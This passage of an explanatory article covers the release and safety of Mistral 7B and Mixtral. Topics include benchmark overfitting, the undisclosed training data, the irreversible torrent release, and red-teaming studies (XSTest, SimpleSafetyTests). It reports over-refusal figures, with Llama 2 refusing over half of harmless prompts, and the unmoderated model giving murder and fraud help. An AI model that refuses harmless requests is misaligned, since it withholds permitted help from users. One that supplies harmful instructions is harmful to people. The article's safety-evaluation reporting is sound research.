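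A model can overfit a benchmark without having seen the test problems, if its developers train it on many similar problems or choose the version that does best on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, so leaked problems probably explain some but not all of the overfitting.

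### The undisclosed training data

Outsiders can't settle the question for Mistral's models because the company did not publish the training data. Neither report names the sources of the text, its amount or any steps to remove benchmark questions. The only detail about Mixtral's initial training data is that it had a larger share of non-English text than Mistral 7B's. Simon Willison complained about this gap when the Mixtral report came out. The missing information also makes the comparison with Llama harder to interpret, since better data could account for much of Mistral's advantage.

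Around the same time, Jiang worked on a more open project, Llemma, a mathematics model released in October 2023 along with its training data. Its developers reported finding a few GSM8K problems in the data. Zhang and colleagues could then check whether these had inflated the model's scores, and they found very little overfitting.

Mistral has not become known for openness about its data since then. The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI companies on what they disclose, ranked Mistral near the bottom.

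## The open release and the dispute over safety

Mistral was more open with its models than with their training data. In late September 2023, it released Mistral 7B by posting a *magnet link* on Twitter without explanation, a string of letters and numbers that file-sharing software uses to find and download a file. The company did the same with Mixtral on 8 December. As Willison noted, that link led to an 87 GB download, and Mistral did not publish a description until three days later.

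### Why Mistral can't take the models back

Mistral released both models under Apache 2.0 and told users of Mistral 7B that they could use it "without restrictions". This is almost right, though people who pass the model on must include the licence and keep the notices of who made it. The Next Web's *Paris-based Mistral releases first generative AI model* (2023) described this as no restrictions beyond attribution. The licence doesn't limit what people use the model for, whereas Meta's licence for Llama 2 came with a list of prohibited uses. Such a list can't stop someone willing to break it, but it gives the company grounds to act against them. Ordinary law still applies, so using Mistral 7B to commit fraud is illegal.

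Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable, so anyone with a copy may keep using and sharing it whatever Mistral decides later. Withdrawal would be impractical anyway, because a torrent, or file-sharing download, has no central server. Everyone who has the file can send pieces of it to others, so the download works as long as one person with a full copy keeps sharing. The link contains a fingerprint computed from the file. A safer version would have a different fingerprint, so Mistral couldn't swap it in under the same link.

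The torrent matters less than it might seem, though, because a developer also can't get back copies that thousands of people have downloaded from an ordinary website. Mistral AI's *Model weights* documentation still had download links for both models even after the company retired Mistral 7B.

### Röttger's complaint and Mistral's reply

Paul Röttger, a safety researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, compiled 178 prompts with Mistral 7B's answers and posted examples on Twitter. The news site 404 Media reported on them in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. The answers included instructions for suicide and murder, and arguments for ethnic cleansing.

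404 Media also ran its own tests and found the model inconsistent. It gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street, but refused to explain how to beat one's wife and suggested a therapist. It argued against excluding Jewish people from higher education, but listed benefits of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav Wars. This looks like a model whose refusals nobody had designed. The public datasets behind the instruct version may have contained some refusals by other chatbots. (404 Media named the base model, but the answers probably came from the instruct version, which is the one that Röttger went on to study.)

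Röttger objected to Mistral's silence about safety, not to open release as such. He told 404 Media that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He said Mistral had either run no safety tests or not shared the results, and that it should have been explicit from the start if it wanted to release an unmoderated model. He thought a well-funded company had a responsibility to do this, especially one that presented its model as an alternative to Llama 2, whose developers had made safety a key design principle.

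Mistral then added a notice to its release page that called the instruct model a "quick demonstration" without "any moderation mechanism" and invited the community to help make it respect guardrails. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote in *XSTEST* that they had shared the model's unsafe answers with Mistral shortly before it added the notice and created an optional safety prompt. They are a party to the dispute, but 404 Media's check of an archived copy of the page fits their account. The notice met Röttger's request for candour about moderation but did not include any test results.

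Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, defended the release at a conference in early October. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. In his view, the safest approach is to build a model that can answer anything and then tell it what not to answer. He said the maker of each application is responsible for distributing it safely, but companies like Mistral should provide the tools.

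This argument has some merit, because the right limits depend on the application. A program that helps moderators sort hate speech has to process text that a homework helper should never produce. But the comparison with a programming language is weak. Someone writing malware in C needs expertise, whereas Mistral 7B supplied the content itself in response to one-sentence questions. Mensch's division of labour also assumes that someone builds an application, but Mistral released a chat-ready version that anyone with a good home computer could use directly.

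Mistral made a second argument on the day of the release, in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). It called open models "precious safeguards" against misuse, because public institutions and companies can audit them for flaws and use them to detect harmful content. Outsiders did audit Mistral 7B within days, but that kind of test does not require a model's weights. Röttger and his colleagues ran the same kind on GPT-4, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. Weights do allow deeper study, such as the experiments in which Dixit and colleagues removed Mixtral's experts. Releasing the weights does not help Mistral detect misuse of its own models, since it can't see what people do with copies on their own machines.

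### How well the guardrails worked

The Mistral 7B report, published about two weeks after the release, has a section on guardrails. Jiang and colleagues offered a *system prompt*, text that an application places before each conversation. It includes the instruction "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content." With this prompt, the instruct model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in their test.

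The prompt made the model slightly less useful. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers out of ten, its score fell from 6.84 to 6.58, just below Llama 2 13B Chat's 6.65. Llama 2's system prompt would have lowered Mistral's score further, to 6.38. Jiang and colleagues also showed that Llama 2 could be too cautious with its own system prompt, refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

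They did not say how many of the 175 prompts the model declined without the system prompt, which is how people first received it. Röttger and colleagues measured this on a different set of 200 unsafe prompts. They also wrote 250 safe prompts that sound similar, such as a question about killing a Python process, to find out how often models refuse harmless requests. They read and classified all the answers themselves, with these results:

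| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (fully + partly) | Safe prompts refused (fully + partly) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.5% + 12.5% | 0.8% + 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with Mistral's system prompt | 87.5% + 9% | 9.6% + 9.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 97.5% + 2.5% | 14% + 15.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat with Meta's original system prompt | 99.5% + 0.5% | 38% + 21.6% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% + 2% | 6.4% + 2% |

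Without a system prompt, Mistral's model fully complied with 128 (64%) of the unsafe prompts. With the system prompt, it fully complied with seven, including requests for help with theft and fraud. This was a big improvement, but it fell short of the perfect result in Mistral's own test. The model was also inconsistent, refusing to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but justifying it against trans and disabled people.

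The results for Llama 2 partly support Mensch. Meta had chosen one set of limits for everyone, and with its original system prompt the model fully or partly refused more than half of the safe prompts. Meta dropped that system prompt after Röttger and others criticised it. But GPT-4, though it had far more resources behind it, did better than the guarded Mistral model on both safe and unsafe prompts, so a model can give fewer harmful answers without refusing so many harmless requests.

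*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect with 100 blunt requests, 20 in each of five areas such as fraud, physical harm and child abuse. Three trained annotators judged the answers of 15 models. Mistral 7B's instruct version gave unsafe answers to 49% of the requests without a system prompt and 10% with Mistral's own. (One passage in the paper gives 46% instead of 49%, but the figures for the five areas average 49%.) Llama 2 13B gave no unsafe answers. The two studies are independent of Mistral but not of each other, since Röttger co-wrote both, and neither tested Mixtral.

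Vidgen and colleagues also tested two chat models that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had built on Mistral 7B. Zephyr-α gave unsafe answers to 9% of the requests and Zephyr-β to 36%, though Hugging Face had used the same datasets for both. So the developers who adapt a model have a lot of influence over its safety, as Mensch argued. But Hugging Face's team wrote that their work did not consider safety, so leaving it to those developers can mean that nobody deals with it.

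### The model as its own moderator

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the instruct model could moderate content. They had it label prompts as acceptable or as belonging to a harmful category, and reported 99.4% precision and 95.6% recall, counting acceptable prompts as positives. At those rates, given 500 acceptable and 500 harmful prompts, the model would pass 478 of the acceptable ones, wrongly block 22, and let through about three harmful ones.

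Vidgen and colleagues got much worse results when they used Mistral's moderation prompt to judge the 3,000 answers in their own study, where it was right 45% of the time. It caught 75% of the unsafe answers but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. Because about 80% of the answers were safe, a filter that passed everything would have been more accurate. The results show that Mistral's 99.4% figure would not carry over to every use, but they don't refute Mistral's figures, since the task was harder. A good refusal can still discuss the dangerous request, so a filter that reacts to the subject will flag it.

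The system prompt and the filter both help a developer who wants a safer application. A company that runs the model on its own service can also use them to restrict users, because it controls what goes in and comes out. Someone who has the weights isn't restricted this way, since they choose the system prompt and whether to use a filter.

### Bias tests for Mixtral

The Mixtral report has less on safety. Jiang and colleagues ran two tests of social bias on the base model but did not test whether Mixtral would help with harmful requests. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to draw out stereotypes about age, race, religion and other categories, Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly, compared with 51.5% for Llama 2 70B.

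The other test, BOLD, has models continue sentences about different groups and measures how positive the results are. Mixtral's average was higher than Llama 2's for gender, profession and political ideology, the same for race and lower for religion. By the report's own figures, Mixtral had a smaller spread, which would indicate less bias, in only two of the five categories. A caption in the report says the spread was smaller in all five, but the main text more accurately calls the spreads similar.

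### The argument over European law

Mensch's argument became political in November 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and considering duties for developers of *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted. He argued that governments ban malware rather than regulate the C language. TIME summarised his position as regulating how people use general-purpose models instead of the models themselves.

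Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* suggested that they wanted to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejected the idea that rules should cover only the finished application. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected that the burden would fall on smaller businesses while a few large developers regulated themselves. A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, went further and argued that the Act should have required all foundation models to have safety layers and undergo *red teaming*, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

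The critics had the better argument on testing. A developer can test a model once before release, while it can still fix the model or hold it back. If only application makers are responsible for testing, each has to test a model it did not train and cannot recall. Mensch's argument is stronger for filters, which need to vary with the application.

Negotiators rejected the full exemption when they agreed on the Act late on 8 December, the day Mistral posted the link to Mixtral. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence do not have to produce most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to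 comply. Neither of Mistral's two reports contains a summary of the training data.

The Act requires safety testing only for models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed. It presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so Mixtral would have needed about 130 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. The Act almost certainly would not have required safety tests for either of Mistral's models. For models of this size, Mensch got much of what he wanted. In March 2025, he called the Act premature but "in a workable state", as Bertuzzi (2025) reported.

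### Marginal risk and irreversible release

An unsafe answer doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous, so many people who study open models ask about *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, books and other models. 404 Media conceded that much of what Mistral 7B wrote was already online. But it pointed out that someone who searched Google for how to kill his wife would first see a link to a domestic violence hotline, while Mistral's model suggested methods.

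Other open models are a better comparison, and they make the case against Mistral look weaker. In the tests by Vidgen and colleagues, OASST gave unsafe answers to 60% of the requests and Dolly v2 to 69%. Both were already public, so Mistral 7B was not the first public model to give such answers. It was more capable, but these studies didn't measure how much that mattered. Researchers could test this by giving some people the model and others only a search engine, then comparing how well the two groups do on a safe stand-in for a harmful task.

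Mistral 7B probably added little to the risk of harms that require expert knowledge, because it was weak on factual questions. It may have added more to the risk of harms that mainly require large amounts of fluent text, such as fraud. Vidgen and colleagues found the most unsafe answers in that area, at 65%.

A company can release a delayed model later, but it can't take back released weights if someone finds a serious flaw, so there is a case for caution even when no one has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Estimates of marginal risk are uncertain, and they can change as people build new tools around a model. It therefore makes sense to test more carefully before releasing weights than before opening a service that the company can correct or close. This argument has limited force for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, because much stronger open models have since overtaken them. It still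 supports Röttger's complaint, since publishing a basic safety test would have taken Mistral very little effort.

### What Mistral has done since

Mistral still holds that safeguards belong around the model. Its 2025 documentation described its open models as "not tuned for safety", so that users could set their own moderation. In November 2024, it released a paid filtering service that sorts text into nine categories, and wrote in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) that "system level guardrails are critical". According to Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, developers can now have a newer version block harmful requests before they reach a model on Mistral's service, and can choose the categories and how strict to be.

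In August 2026, the company released a filter that people can run themselves. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that classifies text and images and fits on a single 16 GB graphics card. A developer writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. Shieldstral returns a score between 0 and 1, based on how likely the model is to produce "yes" rather than "no" as the next token. The developer sets the score at which content is blocked.

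This is a more flexible version of the self-moderation in the Mistral 7B report. To make Shieldstral follow unfamiliar rules, Mistral trained it partly on pairs of texts, each of which breaks one rule but not a very similar one. The company reported that Shieldstral matches or beats open filters up to seven times its size. It also released Shieldstral under Apache 2.0, so a developer can run it alongside Mixtral without sending text to Mistral. The release partly delivers the tools Mensch promised in 2023, though using them is still optional.

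Mistral has made less progress on publishing safety tests. For the December 2025 transparency index, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* examined Mistral Medium 3, a later model whose weights the company has not released. It found no published evaluation of the model's risks. Röttger had made much the same complaint two years earlier.

### Jiang's own view

Mensch's statements show the company's position, not Jiang's. The Mistral 7B report calls guardrails "important for front-facing applications", but Jiang is one of its 18 authors, so the statement is not his alone. The biography published by Ingeniøren lists "superintelligence safe and aligned by design" among the aims of his research. This suggests he wants developers to build safety into very capable systems, but leaves open whether he thinks they should release the weights. His December 2023 post is more relevant to open release,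 but in it he wanted better open models for his own research.
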